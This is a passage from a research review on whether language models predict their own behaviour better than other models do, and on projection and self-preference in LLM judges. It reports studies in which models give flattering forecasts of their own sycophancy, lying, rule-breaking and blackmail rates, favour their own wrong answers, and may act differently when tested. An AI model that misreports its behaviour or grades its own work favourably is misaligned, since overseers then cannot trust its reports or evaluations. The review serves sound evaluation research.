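Here "A on B" is the accuracy of A's predictions of B's scores. Each predictor and each target appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the predictors' general skill and the targets' difficulty cancel out. The formula halves the total because it counts any gain from self-prediction twice, once for each model. In the example, the self-advantage is ½ × (0.80 + 0.65 − 0.75 − 0.70) = 0. If B had scored 0.75 on itself, the self-advantage would be 0.05, and half of A's 0.10 lead over B in predicting A's scores would come from self-knowledge and half from general skill. With more than two models, self-advantage is the average of all the self-predictions minus the average of all the cross-predictions.

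Real models can differ in skill by much more than this. In one experiment without training, Xiao and colleagues had five small models estimate which of their own and one another's answers were correct. Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.79 on its own answers, compared with Gemma3-4B's 0.63 on the same answers. Qwen3-8B was also better on Gemma3-4B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with Gemma3-4B's 0.59. The self-advantage for this pair is −0.04.

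The two predictors also need the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) illustrates this with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model that has just written a sentence can often infer from the strange wording that the temperature was high. Its report of the temperature is evidence of privileged access only if it is more accurate than another model's guess from the same prompt and sentence.

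The formula assumes that skill matters equally for every target, which may not hold if the models differ greatly in ability. When Xiao and colleagues trained models to judge visible answers, Gemma3-27B was 14 points more accurate than Gemma3-4B on the smaller model's answers but only 3 points more accurate on its own answers. The larger model answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a weak predictor can do well on its answers by always predicting success. The self-advantage of −5.7 points for this pair is therefore hard to interpret.

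### The argument for privileged access

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, a study first posted in 2024. Its argument has four steps:

1. Two models train on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, so they learn the same facts about it.
2. If those facts were all that a predictor could use, the first model would have no consistent advantage over a second model of similar or greater ability.
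3. The first model does predict itself better, and the same happens when the models swap roles.
4. The first model must therefore use information about itself that the examples did not contain.

The predictions were about simple properties of short answers. One prompt gave a list of countries and asked for the next one, and the model had to predict the second letter of its reply. In other cases, it had to predict whether a number it produced would be even, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model could not write out any reasoning first, and the researchers collected its actual answer in a separate conversation.

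Before training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. Fine-tuning slightly changed how the models behaved, so they trained the second model on the behaviour of the fine-tuned version. The tests used six datasets that were not part of the training. For the two strongest models tested in both directions, the accuracies were:

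| Predictor | Predicting GPT-4o | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% | 48.5% |

The self-advantage is ½ × (49.4 + 48.5 − 31.8 − 36.6), or 14.8 percentage points. Differences in skill can't explain it, since each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, predicted its own behaviour only 0.8 points better than other models predicted it.

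Two further experiments support the conclusion. In one, models had to predict how likely various answers were, although training had shown them only the most likely answer. For the second letter of an animal's name, the average error of Llama's probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after it trained on its own behaviour. The other model, also trained on Llama's behaviour, had an error of 21.3 points. Llama improved less on other properties.

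In the other experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This evidence is indirect, because another model might have been able to work out the change from the same 1,000 answers.

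Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model would first compute the answer internally and then read off the letter. This would count as privileged access, because another model would compute a different answer. But it would not require the model to store knowledge about itself.

### Had the second model learned all it could?

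The second step of the argument fails if the second model could have learned more about its target. Binder and colleagues checked whether more examples would help. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples, well below the 48.5% Llama achieved when predicting itself.

This shows that more examples of the same kind would not have helped, but better ones might have. The second model learned only a property of each answer, such as the letter "o", and never saw the full answer. Full answers might have taught it more about how the target completes a text. A different model might also have learned more from the same examples. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one model's failure to predict a fact doesn't prove that the fact can't be derived from the data.

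Even so, a gap of 14.8 points is large, and better training probably wouldn't close all of it. The predictions also covered very little, which is a harder problem for the argument.

### Do single answers reveal general tendencies?

A user who wants to know the second letter of a model's answer can find out by running the prompt once. Self-prediction would be more useful for questions that take many trials to answer, such as how often a model gives in to pressure.

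The first version of the paper gives more detail on tests of this kind. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict something about a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review, the name of a story's main character or the response's length. Self-simulation would explain this, since a model may be able to compute one word internally but not a whole story. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

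### Predicting which answers will be correct

A model's success on a question depends on the model, the question's difficulty and the correct answer. Xiao and colleagues applied the crossed design to success on MMLU. The final version of their study, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes more comparisons than the first version.

When the predictors saw only the questions, Llama 3.1 8B predicted its own successes and failures with 69.4% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B predicted them with 69.0%. For Llama3-70B, the figures were 77.6% for the model itself and 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. The self-advantages in this table are calculated from the published results:

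| Models | Answers visible | Self-advantage in accuracy (points) | Self-advantage in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | No | −0.2 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | No | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Yes | −1.8 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −0.7 | −0.014 |

With about 3,500 test questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the differences measured without visible answers could easily be due to chance. The untrained comparison of five small models gives a similar result, with an average self-advantage in AUROC of −0.009.

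For the two largest models, accuracy is a poor measure of self-knowledge. Always predicting success for Llama3-70B would have been right about 78% of the time, roughly as often as either trained predictor. AUROC is more informative. Llama scored 0.747 when predicting its own performance and Qwen scored 0.753 when predicting Llama's, so both were about equally good at telling easier questions from harder ones.

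Self-advantage was slightly negative for both pairs when the answers were visible. This may be because a model that gives a wrong answer tends to judge it correct when checking, while another model is more likely to detect the mistake.

Xiao and colleagues also trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models. With answers visible, it was on average 2.2 points more accurate than eight separate predictors that had each trained on a single target. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own graded answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. The shared predictor had trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each separate one, which may explain part of its lead. But it was also 80.0% accurate on Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never trained on, against 78.7% for a predictor trained on that model's answers.

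Most of what the shared predictor learned therefore applied to language models in general, though the target's name helped a little. In a version that was given the question and the chosen letter, removing the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% and AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

These results don't contradict Binder and colleagues, because a model may be able to predict what it will answer without being able to tell whether the answer is right. Earlier evidence on whether models can tell when they are right was more favourable. Binder and colleagues describe the results of a 2022 experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, on models about as capable as GPT-3, as mixed but generally positive.

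### Predicting behaviour across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, directly tested how well models predict their own general tendencies, using nine evaluations that were each divided into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was an MMLU subject, and the score was how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. The model predicted this rate for each subject, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

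The other evaluations covered:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- use of a forbidden tool under pressure
- accuracy on MMLU
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules as a customer-service agent
- handing the airline's customers over to a human
- lying under pressure
- harmful acts such as blackmail in a simulated company

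There were 12 model entries from six companies. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning.

The researchers calculated a noise ceiling for every combination of model and evaluation. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations because the measured rates were too noisy or the model behaved the same way in every condition. For eight evaluations, they chose the prompts and settings on one set of conditions and then tested them once on another set. The ninth, on harmful acts in a company, had no conditions for tuning, so they used settings chosen on the others. Before the final test, they wrote down what they expected to find.

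The table shows the average correlations in the final test. A set of predictions that never varied counted as 0.

| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
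| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | Their rates in the same conditions | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour much better when they saw the exact items, but the typical result was only 27% of the noise ceiling. Asking models about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking them about themselves, with a difference of 0.03 in favour of the general question (95% interval −0.03 to 0.10).

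The figure of 0.53 is the cross-model mean. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much model-specific behaviour there was to predict:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with the cross-model mean / noise ceiling)²

If the correlation were 0.6 and the ceiling 0.9, the share would be 1 − (0.6/0.9)², or about 0.56. The estimated share was about 0.04 for MMLU accuracy because the same subjects were hard for all the models, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have shown it there. The share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, so a model's failure to predict itself better than others do is more informative on that evaluation. The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, since a model may have stable habits it cannot report.

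The weak result for self-description agrees with the questionnaire study by Contreras, where models' accounts of themselves barely matched human ratings of their behaviour.

### Whose behaviour do the predictions fit?

Other models' predictions about their own scores forecast the target model's scores better (0.35) than the target's own predictions did (0.24). Part of this gap probably comes from averaging, since the 0.35 combines several models' predictions and the 0.24 uses one model's at a time.

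A comparison of single predictors avoids this problem. Blandfort and Pawar took each model's predictions about itself from the exact items and compared them with every model's behaviour. Unlike in the earlier experiments, where predictors were asked about the other model, the predictions stayed the same and only the behaviour used to check them changed. The predictions correlated 0.27 with the predictor's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of 0.02.

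During development, the self-advantage was largest for forbidden tools (0.21) and MMLU accuracy (0.17). In the final test, these fell to −0.11 and 0.03. Of 13 expected results, nine held up fully, one held up partly, and three failed to appear, including this one.

The development data also showed how a self-advantage can arise without self-knowledge. When six of the models saw the MMLU items and predicted a named model's accuracy, they seemed to predict themselves much better (0.41) than others (0.21). But their predictions about other models fitted the predictor's own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's. Reading a question probably led each model to work on it, which affected its prediction whichever model the prompt named.

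A simpler possible explanation for Claude Sonnet 4's lead with the measured rates is that it forecasts better than most of the models. To check, the researchers had six models read one another's records as well as their own. The records were useful, but models did no better with their own, with an average correlation of 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

### The small signal that remains

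Predictions from the exact items had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20) after controlling for the cross-model mean. Most of that correlation came from demographic bias and sycophancy. Predictions from a description added only 0.04, which could be chance.

The 0.12 could reflect slight self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the items well, because the cross-model mean is an imperfect measure of what models have in common. A more direct test uses the difference between a model's prediction about itself and its prediction about AI agents in general. If the model has self-knowledge, this difference should correlate with how its behaviour differs from that of other models. In four versions of the test on the development data, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and every interval included zero.

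### A shift in the flattering direction

Models predicted different scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions were 0.15 lower for "you" when they were given a description (95% interval 0.11 to 0.19) and 0.09 lower when they were given the exact items. For MMLU, where high accuracy is good, their predictions were higher for "you".

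The wording of the question seems to change the kind of answer a model gives. A model asked what it would do often states a policy, such as "I would not", and predicts exactly 0%, but it is more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. More detail in the prompt can make the denials stronger. One Gemini model's average predicted rate for itself fell from 75% to 0% when the prompt explained that the test measured choosing wrong answers for points.

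Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general because it removes much of this bias. With a description, the average prediction was 0.19 too low for "you" and 0.07 too low for AI agents in general. But the general question didn't make individual predictions more accurate, as its mean absolute error was 0.27, slightly larger than the 0.25 for "you". For choosing wrong answers for points, predictions were 0.31 too high with the general question and only 0.02 too low with the question about the model itself, so a flattering shift can make a prediction more accurate.

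The researchers added the comparison between the two questions after seeing the final test results. They predicted beforehand that models would understate their rates, and the models did.

### Do larger models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar compared larger and smaller models on the four evaluations made up of short text exchanges. When the models were given a description, the larger models' correlations were 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. When they were given the exact items, correlations averaged 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. These results don't show that larger models predict better. The researchers had hoped to rule out a gain of more than 0.05, but the interval was too wide.

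Self-advantage did not grow with model size either. Measured against the smaller models' behaviour, it was 0.09 for the smaller models, −0.01 for the larger models without reasoning and 0.03 for the larger models with reasoning. Reasoning improved item-based predictions for two of the three larger models, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

### Training changes the behaviour being predicted

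Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about themselves. They measured how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when doing so meant answering yes than when it meant answering no. This bias varies a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI systems is little help in predicting it. They fine-tuned each of four models on its own answers to such questions and tested it on new topics.

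All four models became much better at predicting their own bias, but the training also changed that bias, by between 0.04 and 0.27 on average. A model can therefore learn to describe accurately how it behaved before the training. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviour changed most, but in their published figures its predictions correlated less with its old behaviour (0.74) than with its new behaviour (0.93). Anyone who trains a model to describe itself has to measure its behaviour again afterwards.

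The gains were also narrow, as the models showed no consistent improvement in predicting their own sycophancy or MMLU accuracy. After this training, Gemma-4-31B's predictions of its own demographic bias improved by 0.41, but the cross-model mean also became a better predictor, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma behave more like other models. The remaining gain of 0.29 is more specific to Gemma.

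In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict properties of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done. The first two columns of figures show accuracy at that task, and the last two show how well the models predicted their general behaviour from descriptions.

| Model | Single answers, before | Single answers, after | General behaviour, before | General behaviour, after |
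|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

These figures compare each model with its earlier self, so they show that the skill can be learned but don't test whether a model predicts itself better than others do. They also show that a model can become much better at predicting single answers with little change in how well it predicts its general behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model computes a single answer internally whenever it reads the prompt, so training only has to make that answer available, whereas a rate over many situations does not exist inside the model at any one moment. They did not examine the models' internal workings.

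The researchers name several limits of their study. It used public evaluations and little reasoning, and the safest large models often misbehaved so rarely that there was nothing to predict. On long tasks the predictor saw only the opening, so its errors may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction. A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The researchers could not fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

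### Which kinds of self-knowledge have support?

The evidence that a model predicts itself better than others do is strongest for short answers to a particular prompt. Binder and colleagues found that each of two models predicted its own answers much better than the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adds a different kind of evidence, from testing whether explanations of a model's answers help other models predict its behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. This held for every model family tested, including Gemma 3, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers.

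Other tests of specific predictions found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each improved substantially, but another model trained on the same facts did just as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results on privileged access mixed. It cites a grammar study in which models' stated judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

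Models can also learn to report facts about how they make decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained models to make choices using random weights for factors such as price. The weights the models reported correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they used. Untrained models could not guess the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. But training may have stored the weights as facts that the models could recall without observing their own decisions.

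The same uncertainty applies to successful self-prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than others do, and attributes this to the concepts each model has learned. It does not regard the results as evidence that models are aware of their own processing. For someone who only needs an accurate forecast, this distinction matters less than where self-prediction works. So far it works mostly for short answers, which are usually quicker to collect than to predict.

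## When predictions reflect the predictor: projection and self-preference

Language models resemble one another, so a model can forecast another system's scores fairly well without using information about that system. Its forecasts may instead reflect its own abilities or a preference for its own work. This can cause three errors, which distort different measures.

A constant shift makes every forecast too high or too low by the same amount, as with the flattering shift in models' forecasts of their own behaviour. In projection, the predictor assumes that the target will perform as the predictor itself would. Self-preference occurs when a model rates its own output above another system's output of equal quality. This is an error in grading rather than forecasting, but it affects any test that compares forecasts with a judge model's grades.

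| Error | Order of items for one target | Average level | Comparison between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | No effect | Too high or too low | No effect if the shift is the same for every system |
| Projection | Looks good if the target resembles the predictor | Close to the predictor's own average | Every system gets the same forecasts |
| Self-preference | No effect if all the judge's own outputs get the same bonus | Too high for the judge's own outputs | The judge's own system ranks too high |

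A constant shift affects calibration but not correlations or AUROC. Projection is harder to notice because it can produce a high correlation. Self-preference mainly distorts win rates and rankings of systems.

### A predictor that reports its own scores

Suppose a predictor forecasts every target's scores by estimating its own. Its estimates correlate 0.9 with its actual scores, which correlate 0.7 with one target's scores. If the random error in the estimates is unrelated to that target's scores, the forecasts correlate 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with them. GPT-5 reached about the same correlation when it forecast benchmark scores from descriptions.

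These forecasts add no information about the target beyond what the predictor's own scores already provide. The partial correlation between the forecasts and the target's scores, controlling for the predictor's own scores, is zero because its numerator is 0.63 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.

The same predictor can seem excellent or useless depending on the target:

| Predictor's own scores and target's scores | Forecasts and target's scores | Partial correlation |
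|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.27 | 0 |

A researcher who tested this predictor only on similar models would find a correlation of 0.81 and might then trust its forecasts for a very different system. If the predictor solves 90% of the items and the target solves 40%, the forecasts would also be 50 points too high on average. Past results for the target could correct that average error but not the order of the forecasts.

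People may be especially unlike the models that predict them. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that two leading models from rival companies agreed with each other 85% as much as a model agrees with itself when it answers again, while two human readers agreed only 15% as much as a reader agrees with themselves. Forecasts based on projection could therefore work well when one model predicts another and still fail when it predicts people.

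A partial correlation above zero doesn't prove that the forecasts contain information specific to the target. If the predictor's own scores have a reliability of only 0.6, the partial correlation in the example becomes 0.42. The forecasts may also reflect how easy each item is for systems in general. Suppose the forecasts, the predictor's own scores and the target's scores each correlate at 0.8 with general easiness and have nothing else in common. Each pair then correlates at 0.64, and the partial correlation given the predictor's own scores is 0.39. To rule out both explanations, the tester has to run the predictor on each item several times and control for the cross-model mean.

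### Testing for projection

One test for projection is to change the named system and keep the items the same. A predictor that only projects will give the same forecasts for every name. If the forecasts do change, the predictor may still be using the name only to infer the system's age and size. To check this for Claude, Shan and colleagues fitted a regression on the release date, the provider and details of the name, such as the number of parameters and words like "mini" or "pro". The regression put 74.4% of pairs of systems in the right order, about 7 percentage points less than Claude did from the name alone. This suggests that Claude used more than these details, at least for systems released before its training data ended. On 44 newer systems from a separate table of scores, Claude's lead over the regression was only 3 points, and the 90% interval reached zero.

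Those estimates were of average accuracy. A predictor could adjust its average for the named target and still rank the questions by how hard they are for the predictor itself, so the tester should also check whether the ranking changes when a different target is named.

Another test scores each set of forecasts against every system's results. If the predictor projects, its forecasts will fit its own scores best, whichever target the prompt names. Forecasts based on general difficulty will fit all similar systems about equally well, while forecasts that use information about the target should fit the target best. Blandfort and Pawar scored models' forecasts of their own behaviour this way and found that the forecasts fitted other models almost as well as the predictors themselves. This suggests that the predictors relied on general knowledge of AI systems rather than projection. But because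 they were forecasting their own behaviour, the result doesn't show whether they would project onto another named system.

Projection also produces a large self-advantage. If two models both behave like the predictor in the example, their self-advantage is ½ × (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.63 − 0.63) = 0.27. Each model predicts itself better than it predicts the other, but its forecasts of the other contain no information specific to that model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes research that fits this pattern. Models predicted other models better the more similar they were, and had no further advantage in predicting themselves.

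The clearest test uses items on which the predictor and the target get different results. Suppose both attempt 100 questions:

| | Target right | Target wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor right | 50 | 20 |
| Predictor wrong | 10 | 20 |

A predictor that forecasts the target will get the same result it did on each question will be right on 70 questions, with an AUROC of 0.67, and wrong on all 30 where their results differ. Always forecasting failure would be right on 20 of those 30, so a predictor has to get more than 20 right to show that its forecasts reflect more than the target's overall weakness. The tester should use one set of runs to find the questions where the results differ and another to score the forecasts, because some differences in a single run are luck.

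### Few direct experiments

Few experiments test projection between language models directly. Such a test needs the predictor's own results, its forecasts for another model, and that model's actual results, all on the same items.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a small pilot, comes close. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Versions of Grok, Mistral and Qwen then forecast which answers would be correct, using the questions and short descriptions of the six models that left out their names. After every 25 questions, the forecasters received the actual results. In half of the 18 runs, they also bet imaginary money on their forecasts.

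In the runs without betting, the predictors overestimated the two weakest targets. They expected Google's Gemma 2 2B to answer 47.6% of the questions correctly, but it answered 22% correctly. For Claude 3 Haiku, they expected 47.8%, and it got 38%. Strong predictors would make this kind of error if they assumed other models had the same abilities. But these predictors expected the three newest targets to answer 94 to 97% correctly, so they were using the descriptions and not just projecting.

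Todasco did not have the predictors answer the questions themselves, so nobody can calculate a partial correlation from the data. The predictors also showed little sign of distinguishing between similar targets, and in 11 of the 18 runs they forecast the same number of successes for the two weakest targets. Without betting, 79.1% of forecasts were correct. Always forecasting each target's more common result would have been correct 86.2% of the time, although the predictors couldn't have known those results at the start.

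Studies in which models predict human performance give more evidence, some of it against simple projection. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty measured on real students, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. Advanced models tended to underestimate the difficulty. On the medical exam, at least 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students.

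The researchers also calculated how hard each question was for the models as a group. This measure's average correlation with student difficulty was 0.28, the same as for the models' ratings. Projection would explain the match, but the ratings barely tracked each model's own mistakes, with an average AUROC of 0.56 and only 0.67 even for GPT-5. The models might have overestimated students because they find the questions easy themselves, but they didn't simply report which questions they would get wrong. However, the prompt for the difficulty ratings included the correct answer, which may have kept a model from recognizing that it would have failed.

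Li and colleagues also told the models to act as weak, average or strong students, which resembles changing the named target. The models' accuracy on the questions typically changed by less than 1 percentage point. Individual roles affected the difficulty ratings inconsistently, but averaging the ratings from all the roles raised the correlation with student difficulty to 0.35.

Psychologists call one form of projection the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what you know when judging what someone else knows. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for it by asking models what characters believe. GPT-4o-mini ignored the characters' beliefs and answered according to the facts, while GPT-5 was almost perfectly accurate and showed no such bias. Projection may therefore depend on the model and the task, but tracking a character's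 beliefs is very different from forecasting which questions another system will fail.

### Do judge models favour their own work?

Self-preference has been studied much more. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) define a judge model as having this bias if it scores its own outputs above other texts by a wider margin than human annotators do. Earlier work had observed the bias in GPT-4 on dialogue benchmarks and in small models that rated summaries.

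The argument for a bias starts from the observation that judges often choose their own outputs. But a strong model's outputs may simply be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, where they could check the answers. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two rates:

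legitimate self-preference = votes for own correct answers / all votes for own answers

harmful self-preference = votes for own wrong answers / all cases where the judge's own answer is wrong

Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between the two abilities. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, had a legitimate self-preference of almost 97% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, but its harmful self-preference was 86% there and 73% on MMLU. The strongest models were rarely wrong, but when they were, they tended to choose their own answer more often than weaker models did.

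The high rate of legitimate self-preference is weak evidence of good judgement. Suppose a judge always votes for its own answer, and that answer is correct in 95 of 100 comparisons. Its legitimate self-preference is 95%, even though it never considers the other answer. The harmful rate is more informative because it is 100% for such a judge.

Even the harmful rate doesn't prove that a judge favours its own work. A judge that got a question wrong may be uncertain which answer is right, or it may accept the same mistake from any model. In either case, it would also vote for another model's wrong answer.

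### A matched control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how often this happens. They took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, and looked for a third model whose answer was also worse than the reference. The judge compared each of the two poor answers with the reference answer:

self-preference = average of (probability of choosing own poor answer − probability of choosing the third model's poor answer)

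For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 an average probability of 54.1%, 20.0 points higher than it gave other models' wrong answers. Well over half of the apparent bias was therefore unrelated to whose answer it was. The 54.1% figure is lower than the 86% in the study by Chen and colleagues partly because it averages probabilities instead of counting final votes.

The researchers applied the control to four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. According to the abstract, only 51% of the examined cases remained statistically significant. Each case pairs a judge with a dataset, and 28 of the 54 cases in the main results table have a p-value below 0.05.

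The abstract then describes the significant cases as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the bias survived. The rest of the paper contradicts this. The introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, and the conclusion reports that only 10.4% exceeds the control.

The results table supports the second reading. In the 50 cases that didn't involve news summaries, the control reduced the measured bias by an average of 89.6%. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred the other model's poor answer to its own, so the figure isn't strictly a share of the bias. But the average rate in those cases fell from 38.8% to 4.8 points, a reduction of 88%. In the four cases on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own poor summaries than other models' poor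 ones.

Uncertainty is only one explanation for these results. The judges' votes were about as uncertain for their own answers as for the other models' answers (correlation 0.85). But the control would give the same result if a judge confidently believed a mistake that several models made.

The control could also remove some real bias, because it counts only the extra credit a judge gives its own answer. Chen and colleagues note that self-preference can mean favouring outputs similar to one's own, and a third model's answer may be similar to the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but less precise results when they used only third-model answers with the same error as the judge's, or only third models of similar overall ability.

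### The bias that remains

A bias may still be present after it loses statistical significance. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B still favoured its own wrong answers by 9.4 points, but there were only 29 such answers and the p-value was 0.051. In other cases the bias was clear even after the control. The table shows the Qwen2.5 judges on MMLU.

| Judge | Probability of choosing own wrong answer | Difference after the control | Wrong answers |
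|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |

The rates before the control show no steady trend, but the differences after it grow with every increase in size. This supports Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that harmful self-preference is greater in stronger models. Chen and colleagues also found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before voting, but with the matched control, the effect of reasoning was inconsistent, and Qwen models sometimes showed more bias.

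Even after the control, the judge may be responding to a writing style it both likes and uses. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by asking ten models to choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. In each of 30 runs, a model chose 20 sentences from the same list of 200, describing possible events, characters, settings and styles. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. Each model had habits recognisable enough for a simple program to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

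When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. The researchers controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose ratings hardly varied. The average advantage for a judge's own selections was then 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). With all ten judges included, it was 0.181 points, but no longer significant when the analysis allowed the effect to differ between judges. The effect varied widely, so some judges may have been biased even though the average was near zero.

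### Labels that name the author

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they chose 40 pairs of selections that the judge had rated about equally, one its own and one by another model. The judge rated every selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", and repeated each rating three times.

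Judges rated selections 0.43 points higher on average when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled "another language model". The actual author made almost no difference (0.02 points), and the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. Compared with their earlier ratings without labels, six judges rated selections higher when labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised their ratings for selections labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for those labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its ratings for both.

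The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models. Another model first rewrote the proposals in a common style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the label "your own" raised the overall rating by 0.20 points and the novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12.

A model's preference can also depend on which model it is told it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match the names of AI models to positive and negative words. On its public website, GPT-4o made the choice that favoured GPT over Claude or Gemini 90 to 98% of the time. Through the programming interface, where it was not told its identity, it did so 51 to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Telling it that it was ChatGPT raised the rate to 91 to 94%, and telling it that it was the rival model lowered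 the rate to less than 1%.

The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, so seeing the name alone does not explain the effect. Matching words is very different from grading answers, but Lehr and colleagues report similar effects in evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies. Results from the API may not apply to the public website, so tests of a judge should use the same identity instructions it will have in its intended use.

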